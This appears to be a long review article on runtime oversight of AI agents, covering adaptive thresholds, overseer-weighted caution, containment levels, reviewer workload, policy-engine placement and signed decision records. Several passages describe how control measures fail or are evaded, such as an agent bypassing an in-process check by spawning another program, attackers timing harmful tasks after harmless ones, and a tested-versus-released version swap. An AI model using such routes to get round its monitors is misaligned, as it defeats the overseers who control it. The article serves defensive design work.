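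The method keeps a running score for each candidate threshold. It sends cases to the expert at random, with a probability of 1 divided by the cube root of the total number of cases. For 8,000 cases, this is 1/20, or about 400 checks. After the expert answers, the software calculates how every candidate threshold would have done on that case, including those it was not using. In this example, it multiplies each threshold's shortfall by 20, because each checked case represents about 20 cases. For its own decisions, the software picks a threshold at random, favoring those with better scores.

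Random selection makes this estimate fair. If staff checked only the cases that looked suspicious, the scores would represent those cases rather than the whole stream.

The guarantee is weak for short streams. With n candidate thresholds and T cases, the expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln n) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a setting that the company chooses. With 32 thresholds and 8,000 cases, the second term is about 0.24, so a setting of 0.90 guarantees only 66 per cent coverage. With a million cases it guarantees about 85 per cent, from some 10,000 checks. These figures are slightly pessimistic about the software's own decisions, because they count every case sent to the expert as not covered.

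Skalse and colleagues tested the method on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 prompts that attackers might use to disguise a harmful request. The classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, was 79 per cent accurate on these and 59 per cent accurate on the disguised ones. The method checked the answer in about 5 per cent of cases. Adaptive conformal inference, which used the answer in every case, gave smaller prediction sets with similar coverage, but Skalse and colleagues describe the gap as surprisingly small.

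On disguised prompts, with β at 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, the sets contained the right label 72 per cent of the time but were still rather large, averaging three labels. If a set contains "safe" and two unsafe labels, the company still needs a rule for what to do. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it does not cover an attacker who adjusts each prompt after seeing the response to the previous one.

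### Adjusting how cautious an agent is

Thresholds are not the only thing that a company can recalibrate. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose Calibrated Collective Oversight, which adjusts how much weight an agent's choices give to the concerns of its overseers. The overseers are usually weaker language models that score each action the agent is considering. One of those actions is a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or asking a person. The system picks the action with the highest value of

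usefulness − λ × penalty

The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the baseline. After each action, the system updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not (the method also allows values in between), α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size. This is almost the same rule as before, with the sign reversed because a higher λ means more caution.

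Suppose the reporting agent can email a report to an outside partner, with a usefulness of 0.9, or save a draft, with a usefulness of 0.2. The draft is the baseline, so its penalty is 0, and the email has a penalty of 2. The agent sends the email when 0.9 − 2λ is more than 0.2, which is when λ is below 0.35. Suppose also that λ starts at 0, the target is 0.10 and η = 0.3. If the partner misuses every report, each email raises λ by 0.27, so after two emails λ is 0.54 and the agent saves drafts. Each harmless draft lowers λ by 0.03. After seven drafts, λ is 0.33 and the agent sends another email. From then on, it sends one harmful email in every ten steps.

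The long-run rate of harm is 10 per cent, exactly as guaranteed, but the system has not learned that the partner is untrustworthy. A target rate in this kind of rule works as an allowance that the system will use up whenever the riskier action looks more useful.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss exceeds the target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof requires a baseline that never causes harm, and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If all the overseers scored a harmful action exactly like the baseline, no value of λ would rule it out. Delays in reporting losses only slow the convergence, provided the delays have a fixed limit.

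In the main test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50 per cent chance of containing a vulnerability inserted on the researchers' instructions. The least thorough never contained a deliberately inserted vulnerability and served as the baseline. Ten overseers based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

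| Setting | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by a random mixture with the same rate of vulnerable patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The rate of vulnerable patches followed the target closely, which is the paper's main claim. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, suggests that the overseers contributed little. A company could get 9.7 per cent vulnerable patches by using the unsupervised choice for about 18 per cent of issues, picked at random, and the baseline for the rest. It would expect to solve 15.0 per cent of issues, one fewer out of 300 than with ten overseers. The system controlled the rate of harm mostly by choosing the baseline more often, not by recognising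 which patches were bad. With a target of 10 per cent, it solved ten more issues than the baseline alone and accepted 29 vulnerable patches.

The adaptive rule was more clearly useful when conditions changed. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. Calibrated Collective Oversight stayed within about 2 percentage points of its target, while an adaptive majority vote among the overseers temporarily rose well above it.

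Overman and Bayati also used text-based games in which players can lie, steal or betray others to get ahead. In one game, with a target of 10 per cent, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9 per cent with oversight and 21.5 per cent without it. The agent's reward was 49 points with oversight instead of 54, a difference within the variation between runs.

In both tests, the system received feedback after every action on whether that action had caused harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such feedback is often sparse in practice, and that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. For example, if an agent can delete a production database, the company can't wait for the first deletion to learn that λ was too low.

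### Learning a threshold by trial

In RiskGate, Marín and Chaudhary treat the choice of a threshold as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate threshold is a machine, and its payout depends on how many false alarms and missed anomalies it produces.

RiskGate uses a standard algorithm called discounted UCB1. It calculates each threshold's average reward, adds a bonus that is larger for thresholds it has tried less often, and uses the threshold with the highest total. The bonus makes it occasionally retry thresholds it has rarely used, in case they have become better. The discount reduces the weight of old results. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a result from 100 rounds ago counts about 37 per cent as much as a new one. Without the discount, years of results from an old version of the agent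 could outweigh a month of results from the new one.

The threshold the software selects depends on the penalty for each type of error. Marín and Chaudhary give −2 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative, and describe this as a conservative choice that favors false alarms over missed violations. On the usual meaning of these terms, the penalties favor missed violations instead. A strict threshold with 10 false alarms and 2 missed anomalies would score −22, while a looser one with 4 false alarms and 10 missed anomalies would score −18, so the software would select the looser one. A company using these penalties would want to check which penalty the code applies to each type of error.

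A bandit needs feedback on whether each alarm was right, so the problem of missing answers applies here too. Trying out a loose threshold will also let through some actions that do real harm. Like the rest of RiskGate, the bandit is still untested.

### Should thresholds be allowed to loosen?

Adaptive conformal inference and Calibrated Collective Oversight both become stricter after an error and looser after a run of good results. The loosening restores an agent's usefulness when a problem has passed, and it corrected the overcautious margin in Besanson's test.

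An attacker can also manipulate the recalibration. In the email example, seven harmless drafts were enough to bring λ back below 0.35, so someone who can give the agent tasks could supply seven harmless ones and then a harmful one. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers even hostile sequences, but it limits only the average. With a target of 10 per cent, an attacker can have about one success in ten attempts and can choose when it happens.

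Marín and Chaudhary give this risk as their reason for a one-way rule. RiskGate's Autopilot, which responds automatically, may keep a limit, tighten it or stop the agent, but may never loosen the limit. They prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted response, because it can always stop the agent. They hypothesize that tightening would keep an agent within its limits without stopping it, but leave this for later tests.

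The drawback is that the effects of false alarms accumulate. Suppose a company limits an agent to 100 external emails a day, and a false alarm each month cuts the limit by 10 per cent. After a year the agent can send only 28 a day, although it has done nothing wrong. Someone will eventually have to reset the limit, and if the company has no procedure for that, staff may turn the monitor off.

Tightening can also entrench unequal treatment. Marín and Chaudhary describe how an adaptive threshold might do this. A system with few records for a minority group starts with a stricter threshold for that group, blocks more of its applications, counts the blocks as further anomalies and so keeps the threshold strict. Missing outcomes make this worse, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay a loan and show that the block was wrong. RiskGate separately checks for differences in block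 rates, but an Autopilot that can't loosen anything could respond only by treating everyone else more strictly or by stopping the agent, neither of which would help wrongly blocked applicants.

A sensible compromise would let software tighten a threshold immediately but require a person to review a random sample of blocked cases before approving any loosening. If reviewers examined 50 of the 500 loan applications blocked in a month and found 30 of those 50 harmless, the company would have direct evidence that the threshold was too strict. An attacker could still flood the system with harmless cases to influence the sample, so reviewers would need to check the results by customer or source as well as in total.

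The right choice probably also depends on the harm. Overspending is frequent, measurable and usually affordable, so a company can let a budget margin adjust in both directions. A target rate makes little sense for deleted databases, where a fixed ban or human approval would be safer.

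## What should happen when an alarm is raised?

A company can respond to a monitor's alarm in many ways, from recording more of what the agent does to shutting it down. A strong response limits the harm if the alarm is right, but it can also cause harm, especially if the alarm is false or the agent is halfway through a task.

### Four levels of containment

MI9 has four levels of containment. Wang and colleagues mention a trading agent as a case where an abrupt stop is dangerous, and extending their example shows how the levels differ. Suppose an agent is buying $1 million of shares for a bank and will then hedge them with a second trade that gains value if the shares fall. Before it places the hedge, but after it has bought the shares, a drift detector raises an alarm about unusually large positions. If the bank shuts the agent down now, the shares stay unhedged. A 2 per cent fall in their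 price before anyone steps in would cost the bank about $20,000, most of which the hedge would have covered.

At the first level, state-preserving monitoring, the agent keeps working while MI9 collects more events and prompts a person to confirm high-risk decisions. The agent can still place the hedge, but it may have to wait for a trader's approval.

The second level, planning intervention, lets the agent finish its current task but blocks new plans and changes of goal until someone has reviewed the case. The hedge goes ahead because it belongs to the current task, but the agent can't start another purchase. This is a poor response if the current task is the problem, because an agent following planted instructions to buy a worthless share could finish buying it.

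Tool restriction, the third level, removes certain kinds of tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only ones. If the bank removes every trading tool, the agent can see the unhedged shares but can't hedge them. A better restriction would allow trades that reduce the bank's risk and block those that increase it. Wang and colleagues' own example is a trading agent whose position sizes drift. They combine closer monitoring with limits on position size until a person has reviewed the case.

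The fourth level, execution isolation, moves the agent to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect. Staff can then see what the agent would do next. But any hedge it places there is simulated, so the agent receives a confirmation while the real shares remain unhedged. This leaves the bank's position as exposed as a shutdown would, so a trader would need to take over at the moment of isolation.

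MI9 reserves termination for critical violations that the four levels have failed to contain. Wang and colleagues argue that a shutdown can corrupt the agent's saved state, and that blocking an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision of a whole trading desk. This caution makes less sense for an agent that is copying a customer database to an outside address, because the damage grows every second the agent keeps running. MI9 chooses a level based on the type of violation, the agent's risk tier and the context, so it can skip the milder levels when a violation is serious. If the agent has created subagents, MI9 can remove the same tools from them so that the agent can't delegate the forbidden work.

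Each organisation has to design the scoring model used to set the containment level. The MI9 results give one blocking rate for the whole system, so they don't show whether graded containment is less disruptive than simply stopping the agent.

### Tightening, pausing and undoing

RiskGate's Autopilot may only tighten limits or stop the agent. It tightens limits when the Viability Index falls below 0.3, when the system is predicted to cross a limit too soon, or when the system has already crossed one. If the relevant threshold is already as tight as the settings allow, Autopilot stops the agent.

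Marín and Chaudhary count a controlled stop as acceptable when they prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted response, but a stop wouldn't be acceptable for the bank with unhedged shares. The kill switch in RiskGate's design offers a way round this, because it blocks all tools except safe ones. A bank could classify the tools for hedging and closing positions as safe, provided they can't also open new positions.

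The problem of stopping is more obvious with robots, since a robot arm may be holding something when the alarm comes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, propose a governance layer for agents that act in the physical world. After an alarm, it can let the agent continue, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. In one example, a robot is fetching an object when someone walks into its workspace. The software pauses the robot, records its progress and switches to human supervision. The restriction ends and the robot resumes once the area is clear, whereas a threshold that RiskGate has tightened stays tight until an operator changes it.

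Rollback means returning to an earlier safe state. In this system, each capability's description includes how to reverse it. For grasping an object, the rollback is to release it and retract the arm. Some capabilities, such as inspecting an area, have no rollback.

Qin and colleagues tested the layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures, compared with 33.4 per cent when the agent acted without governance. Rollback succeeded only 53.3 per cent of the time, partly because not every capability supports it. The monitor detected 61.3 per cent of violations during execution. That result mostly reproduces the researchers' settings, which fixed the chance of detection at between 30 and 90 per cent depending on the environment, with an average of 60 per cent, so it is little evidence of how well real monitors work. The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of cases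 in which a person came too close, because it checked for people in just one of the four environments.

Some actions in office software are also irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that an outsider has read. The bank can sell its shares again, but only at the current price, so it still loses $20,000 after a 2 per cent fall. Before an agent starts work, a company would do well to list the actions it can't reverse and require approval before the agent takes any of them.

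### Who may restore permissions?

In RiskGate, only a human operator can loosen a limit or restart a stopped agent. MI9's second level also lasts until a person has reviewed the case. MI9 also keeps a list of who may grant which permissions, makes grants expire, and by default refuses any change of goal that would move an agent to a higher risk tier. None of the three papers tests how much evidence a reviewer should need before restoring access.

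The person who decides should probably not gain from a quick restart, as a trader would if their bonus depended on the agent. Another agent that reads the same documents shouldn't decide either, because instructions planted in them could influence both agents. Marín and Chaudhary warn that an attacker who steals the credentials for overriding a limit can loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. RiskGate can't remove this risk entirely, since its operators need some way to undo excessive tightening. Requiring two people to approve a restoration would make a single stolen password less useful.

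The evidence needed to restore an agent's access depends on what caused the alarm. If the trading agent took larger positions because a client had ordered them, a reviewer can check the order and restore access at once. If the agent followed planted instructions, staff should remove the source and run the task again in isolation. If nobody can find the cause, the bank could restore access gradually, starting with read-only tools and then allowing small trades.

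A short trial proves little. If 1 per cent of the agent's trades were harmful, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 trades without a harmful one. A clean run of 300 therefore gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, while a clean run of 20 gives the same confidence only that it is below about 14 per cent. These figures assume that staff can recognise a harmful trade soon after it happens, but Marín and Chaudhary note that fraud investigations and other reviews may take hours to months to establish whether a decision was right. It might therefore be sensible for restored permissions to expire, so that someone has to look at the later evidence before renewing them.

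### Why most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are false grows as harmful actions become rarer. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones:

real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

The company gets about 5,095 alarms a day, and only one in 54 is real.

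This affects how strong the first response should be. If the company gives every alarm the same response, the harm it prevents in 95 harmful cases has to outweigh the disruption it causes in 5,000 harmless ones. The average harm prevented must be at least 53 times the average cost of interrupting a harmless action. A brief delay that costs $1 is worthwhile if a harmful action would do more than $53 of damage. A shutdown that costs $20,000 would have to prevent more than $1 million of damage per harmful action. It usually makes sense to begin with a mild restriction and strengthen it when separate evidence supports the alarm.

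Some improvements to the monitor help much more than others:

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Catches every harmful action | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Flags 0.25% of harmless actions | 95 | 2,500 | 3.7% |
| Flags 0.01% of harmless actions | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Original monitor plus a second check that keeps 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones | 86 | 250 | 25% |

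The second check in the last row cuts alarms by 93 per cent but also discards nine or ten real ones a day. A company might accept missing those for minor overspending but not for payments to strangers.

### What reviewers can handle

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 5,095 alarms take about 425 hours. The company would need 53 people working eight hours a day without a break. If it had enough staff for only 4,000 reviews a day, the queue would grow by 1,095 a day and pass 7,600 within a week. Actions held for approval would wait longer and longer, including the 98 per cent that are harmless. If the company let flagged actions go ahead and reviewed them later, reviewers would often discover harm too late to prevent it.

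Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's work, because a tired reviewer who approves every flagged action without looking will be right 98 per cent of the time. If careful reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the real alarms, they and the monitor together stop about 86 of the 100 harmful actions. If fatigue lowers that rate to 50 per cent, they stop about 48, although the monitor works as well as before.

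Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and that 71 per cent of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. They expect reviewing agents to require more specialist knowledge. When a bank's agent rejects a new client, for example, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client.

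A company could check reviewers' attention by adding harmless test cases that look like real violations to the queue. If it added 50 a day, about one alarm in 35 would need a reviewer to say no, instead of one in 54. The company would also learn what share of such cases its reviewers catch.

Random sampling reduces the workload but is a poor way to find rare harm. A random tenth of the alarms would contain nine or ten real ones and leave about 85 real ones unreviewed. Sampling the actions that the monitor did not flag would find even less, because only five of about 995,000 are harmful. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of these actions a day would find a harmful one about every 200 days. Random samples are much better for estimating the false-positive rate, which recalibration requires. To catch harmful actions, the company should first review the alarms with the most serious possible consequences.

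### What monitoring costs

Checking simple rules takes a tiny fraction of the time needed for human review. The two checks that Qin and colleagues run before each action took 0.47 microseconds on average in their simulation. A five-minute human review takes more than 600 million times as long. Checks that call a language model fall between the two. QuadSentinel's checks, for example, added about a third to the agents' running time.

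Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that check another model's output for violations of a written policy. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic has reduced the extra cost they add to running the model from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. It now runs a light check on all traffic and reserves the expensive analysis for the small share that the light check flags.

If the heavier analysis still added 23 per cent overhead wherever it ran, a total overhead of 1 per cent would mean that it ran on at most about 4 per cent of traffic. But anything the light check misses never reaches the heavier analysis. The 1 per cent figure is for checks on a model's output. A monitor that reads an agent's whole execution path could add more overhead, because the path gets longer with every step.

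Logging is expensive for a similar reason. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents verify identities and credit histories for new clients. They argue that it would be impractical to store and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents, and that the records are spread across companies that do not share them. They give no price, but a log can grow quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's history, a task of 100 steps produces 100,000 tokens. A log that saves the model's full input at every step would contain about 5 million, because each input repeats the earlier steps. Saving only the new part of each input avoids most of this storage.

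Network engineers cut their logging costs by recording, for example, one packet in 1,000. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend similar sampling for agents. If a company logged a random one in 1,000 steps, the chance that the log would include both the reading of a file and the email that leaked it would be one in a million. Sampling whole tasks would keep such sequences together. The policy engine would still need to track every step while a task was running, even if the company did not store the steps afterwards.

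Srikumar and Nguyen also want companies to match the amount of monitoring to the risk. At present, engineering budgets tend to decide it. An agent that summarises meetings would get less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. The amount should depend on the agent's access as well as its job, so a meeting summariser should get more monitoring if it covers board meetings and can send email.

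### Do people trust the system too much?

A reviewer will approve harmful actions if they trust an agent too much and block harmless ones if they trust it too little. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a system that tracks a person's trust as they work and intervenes when that trust differs from an estimate of how trustworthy the AI is. They tried it with a chatbot, not an agent that acts through tools.

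Fifteen people took part, five each in hiring, finance and law, and eight had a background in the field. Each completed two or three tasks, which produced 144 recorded steps. At each step, the participant accepted or rejected the chatbot's answer and gave four ratings, such as how reliable the answer seemed. The system combined the decision and the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 1, and the decision counted for about 85 per cent of the new evidence.

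The chatbot's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general benchmark called MMLU. A researcher then secretly altered some of the participant's prompts to make the chatbot produce a flaw, correct an answer or explain itself. The researcher also decided how strongly each event should count for or against the chatbot, so the score did not measure the chatbot's reliability.

The system subtracts the chatbot's score from the person's. If the result is above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the field, the system reports over-trust and tells the person to verify the output carefully. If the result is equally far below zero, it reports under-trust and tells them that the chatbot generally performs well.

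In one legal session, the participant's trust was 0.876 when an inserted flaw lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492. The gap of 0.384 counted as over-trust, but the system had lowered the score before the participant saw the flawed answer. The participant's trust fell to 0.650 at the next step, so some of the recorded over-trust came from a delay in the measurements.

Participants' trust in the chatbot did not change after 16 of the 25 events that lowered its score. When the standard warning appeared alone, trust stayed the same at 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Corrections narrowed the gap between trust and the score in all six cases of over-trust, and additional explanations did so in one of four. But the researchers counted every correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which automatically raised its score and narrowed the gap. Participants' trust rose in three of the six cases, so the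 narrower gap does not show that they had become more careful.

Although the study was small, it shows that the system's settings did not work as planned. All 15 sessions began in under-trust because the participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, well below the chatbot's starting score of 0.925. Under the intended thresholds, the system should have intervened at 103 of the 144 steps. Law had the strictest threshold because of its higher risk, but it had the lowest share of interventions.

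The study can't show how the interventions affect people in general. It had only five participants in each field, and several steps from one person are not independent observations. The researchers also chose when to intervene, and 8 of their 21 corrections and explanations came within two steps of a fall in trust. Ding and colleagues say their findings describe the system, not its users, and they want later versions to score the chatbot automatically and choose interventions at random.

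A better test of agent oversight would give reviewers a mix of actions already known to be harmful or harmless and count how many harmful ones they approved with and without an intervention. The test would need about 200 harmful cases under each condition to distinguish reliably between reviewers who catch 80 per cent of harmful actions and those who catch 90 per cent, and more if the same few people judged all the cases.

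## Where must the governing software sit, and how can its decisions be checked?

A policy engine can block only the actions that reach it, so a company should put it where the agent can't bypass it. The main options are a service the agent calls voluntarily, a library inside the agent's program, and a separate layer between the agent and its tools. Wherever it sits, the engine can sign a record of each decision so an auditor can check whether it applied the company's rules correctly. The record can't show that the rules were sensible or that the information the engine used was accurate.

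### Three places for the policy engine

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. In the voluntary arrangement, the agent asks the policy engine for permission before each payment because its prompt tells it to. This is easy to set up, but an agent that misreads its prompt or follows planted instructions may pay without asking. In an internal Microsoft test of 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection, and more than one in four attacks succeeded. The test covered policy violations in general, but there is little reason to expect a model to be more reliable about asking for permission. Human approval has the same weakness if the agent decides when to request it. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* (2026), Microsoft's annual security report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk" for a similar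 reason.

With a library, developers put the check in the code that runs the agent's tools. The language model can't skip the check, because ordinary software calls it. But the check shares a process (a running program with its own memory) with the agent. An agent that can run code might alter the check, or start another program that pays the supplier without going through the check.

A separate layer is harder to avoid if it alone can make payments. The layer has to hold the bank credentials, and the network has to block any other connection from the agent to the bank. An agent with its own copy of the credentials and another route to the bank can bypass the layer. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, proposes enforcement outside the agent's program so that the agent has less influence over decisions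 about itself.

A separate layer should usually add little delay. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives less than 0.1 milliseconds for evaluating a policy and 1 to 10 milliseconds for a network round trip. If an agent makes 100 tool calls, the round trips add at most a second.

### Microsoft's toolkit and AgentKernel

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source collection of runtime controls. It mainly supports the voluntary service and the library. Microsoft's *Integration Tiers* rates three ways of installing it against 11 agent risks, based on a list from the security organisation OWASP:

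| Installation | Changes to the agent's code | Risks fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar, a separate service that runs beside the agent | None | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Library | 10 to 50 lines | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Full integration | More than 100 lines | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The ratings reflect which features each installation includes, not how many attacks it stops. At least one rating looks generous. Microsoft rates the library as fully covering attempts to hijack an agent's goals because it can detect prompt injection, but according to the list of known limitations, the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning.

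The sidecar has the lowest ratings, although it runs outside the agent's process. One reason is that it doesn't intercept tool calls automatically. The software that coordinates the agent has to call it, and Microsoft warns that an agent that bypasses this software also bypasses governance. Microsoft lists automatic interception as planned.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises Microsoft's toolkit for running its policy engine in the same process as the agent. The paper proposes a rival system, but Microsoft's own documents largely support the criticism. They describe the toolkit as application-layer software that does not provide operating-system isolation, and recommend containers and network restrictions to catch escape attempts. The criticism applies to the library and the full integration, but not to the sidecar. Microsoft also warns that if a developer forgets to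 load any policies, the engine allows every action, while the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

AgentKernel would place a mandatory layer between an agent and everything it uses, including its model, memory and tools. The layer would also compare each approved tool call with what the computer then does. Suppose the payments agent calls a tool that creates a PDF receipt, and the tool starts a second program that connects to the bank. A check of the tool's name and inputs would find only a request for a PDF. AgentKernel is designed to monitor the second program too and block the connection, because permission to create a PDF doesn't include permission to contact the bank. The paper lists its contributions as a diagnosis, a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so the case for AgentKernel rests on argument and on the long use of similar protections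 in operating systems.

Wang (2026) and Zou and colleagues seem to disagree about placement because they judge it by different criteria. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang rates interception by a library inside the agent's program as "strong" and interception by a gateway as only "moderate", based on how much of an action the software can observe and control. Zou and colleagues are concerned with whether an agent can escape the software. A company could use a library to collect the context of a payment and a separate gateway, which holds the bank credentials, to make the final check.

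Microsoft has since added a policy layer to the toolkit, described in *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*. ACS can check an agent at eight points, including before and after each tool call, and denies the action if the evaluation fails. The older design could not connect a permitted database read with a permitted message that leaked the data. ACS can, but it keeps no memory between checks, so the software around the agent has to supply information about the read. That software also has to call ACS and enforce its decision, so ACS does not make the check harder to bypass.

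Limiting an agent's credentials reduces the harm it can do if it bypasses the check. The toolkit does not withdraw credentials when an agent moves to a new task, so an attacker who takes over the agent could use access left from an earlier task. In October 2026, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, a feature meant to give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only while the task needs it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026).

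### One payment, from request to replay

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that checks each action against three authorities: the permissions delegated to the agent, rules signed by its owner, and a contract from the service that will carry out the action. The contract specifies, for example, whether the action is reversible. Each check returns "permit", "review" or "deny", and AgentBound applies the strictest result.

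Suppose the agent wants to pay a supplier $12,000. The record might contain:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Pay $12,000 to the supplier's account for invoice 208 |
| Delegated permissions | Reference to a grant that allows payments up to $20,000 |
| Owner's rules | Version 3, with its hash; payments over $10,000 need human approval |
| Bank's contract | Version 7; payments cannot be reversed |
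| Answers | Permissions: permit. Owner's rules: review. Bank's contract: permit |
| Decision | Review, with human approval required |
| Signatures | The agent's, then AgentBound's |

A manager's approval satisfies the review but can't raise the $20,000 limit. AgentBound would deny a payment of $25,000 whoever approved it.

The hash is a short fingerprint of the owner's rules that changes if anyone edits them. Without it, someone could edit version 3 without changing its number. The agent signs the record with a secret key, and the AgentBound service then signs both the record and the agent's signature. Anyone with the matching public keys can detect later changes to the record.

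Signatures on individual records do not show whether other records are missing. Microsoft's *Tutorial 33 — Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts* addresses this by including the hash of the previous record in each new one, so deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain. The format draws on Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), a draft that is not yet an agreed standard. However, deleting the most recent records still leaves a valid chain, and anyone with the signing key can alter a record and rebuild the chain. A company could guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party.

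Six months later, an auditor can replay the decision by retrieving version 3 of the owner's rules, checking its hash and the signatures, and evaluating the original request again. The answer should be "review", as before. This works only if the auditor has every input that affected the decision. If a rule depends on how much the company had already paid the supplier that week, the record needs to include that total. Wang's system recalculates the decision this way and reports missing evidence, a changed policy or a different risk result.

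The policy version matters particularly for agents that run on a schedule. If an agent pays suppliers every Friday, AgentBound gives it a new short-lived permission for each run and attaches the latest version of the owner's rules. A rule change made on Thursday then applies on Friday, while older records still refer to the old rules.

Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that would measure, among other things, the share of violations AgentBound lets through. They have left the results for a future release.

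### Recording approvals and outcomes

Kaul and colleagues' sample record shows that an action needed human approval, but not who gave it or what happened next. Similarly, the log in Microsoft's toolkit shows that the engine allowed an action, but not whether the action achieved its intended result.

Proof-Carrying Agent Actions continues the record through five checkpoints. The software evaluates the proposed action, opens a record, stores what the agent assumed, waits for approval if necessary, and records the outcome. For the payment, the agent might have assumed that nobody had already paid the invoice. The record also shows whether the action affects something outside the company, whether the agent used a company or personal account, and whether the approval step could have stopped the action. In some systems it could not, because the governing software receives a report only after the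 payment is made.

Wang tested this design on 24 scenarios, each repeated in four types of agent system, for a total of 96 cases. The software had to allow the action, simulate it first, request approval or block it:

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Full system | 100% |
| Without information about where the action goes and which account it uses | 87.5% |
| Without information about whether approval can stop the action | 91.7% |
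| Without the part that protects the record's integrity | 100% |
| Static rules | 58.3% |
| A single risk score | 37.5% |

The static rules caught every severe case, but only 40 per cent of their blocks were correct. Without integrity protection, the records were no longer stable enough to verify, but the decisions were just as accurate, so protecting a record does not by itself improve the decision in it.

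The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Wang tested his own implementation on a benchmark maintained with it, and withholds the scenarios, thresholds and some of the rules. He says the score shows close agreement with the categories the benchmark was designed to test. The four versions of each scenario are not independent, so the test is closer to 24 cases than 96. A quarter of the cases used systems that may report actions only after they happen, so a correct decision to block might have stopped nothing. Partly because of such systems, the records contained only about 52 per cent of the entries expected from the software running the agents.

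### Evidence from independent parties

Suppose a fraudster sends the payments agent a genuine-looking invoice with a new bank account number. The amount is within the agent's limit, a manager approves it, and both signatures are valid, but nobody checks the account. Every replay will show that the engine followed its rules, even though the company paid a fraudster. The record can still help investigators find the rule and the approver that let the payment through.

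*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes attestation for such cases, meaning that independent parties certify the facts an action depends on. The agent first requests the action from a central hub. The hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required. For a payment, the purchasing system might certify that the goods arrived, and a supplier register might certify the bank account. Each sends the agent a signed statement with the request's identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the statements, applies a fixed policy, and either makes the payment or gives the agent a narrow permission to make it.

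The agent can't forge a statement because it does not have the other parties' keys, and it can't reuse one from an earlier payment because the identifier would be wrong. It also has no standing authority to make payments, so it gains nothing by skipping the hub.

The wording of the statements still matters. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent wants to release new software, and a testing service certifies that the tests passed, but the signed statement does not identify the version of the code. Unless the hub ties the request to one version in some other way, the agent could have one version tested and release another. A statement about a payment should include the account and the amount.

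Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature does not make a statement true. If the fraudster has already changed the supplier register, the register will certify the wrong account. A fact may also change after a party certifies it, and a short expiry time reduces this risk but does not remove it. The method also does not stop an agent from reaching a harmful goal through a series of actions that each have valid evidence.

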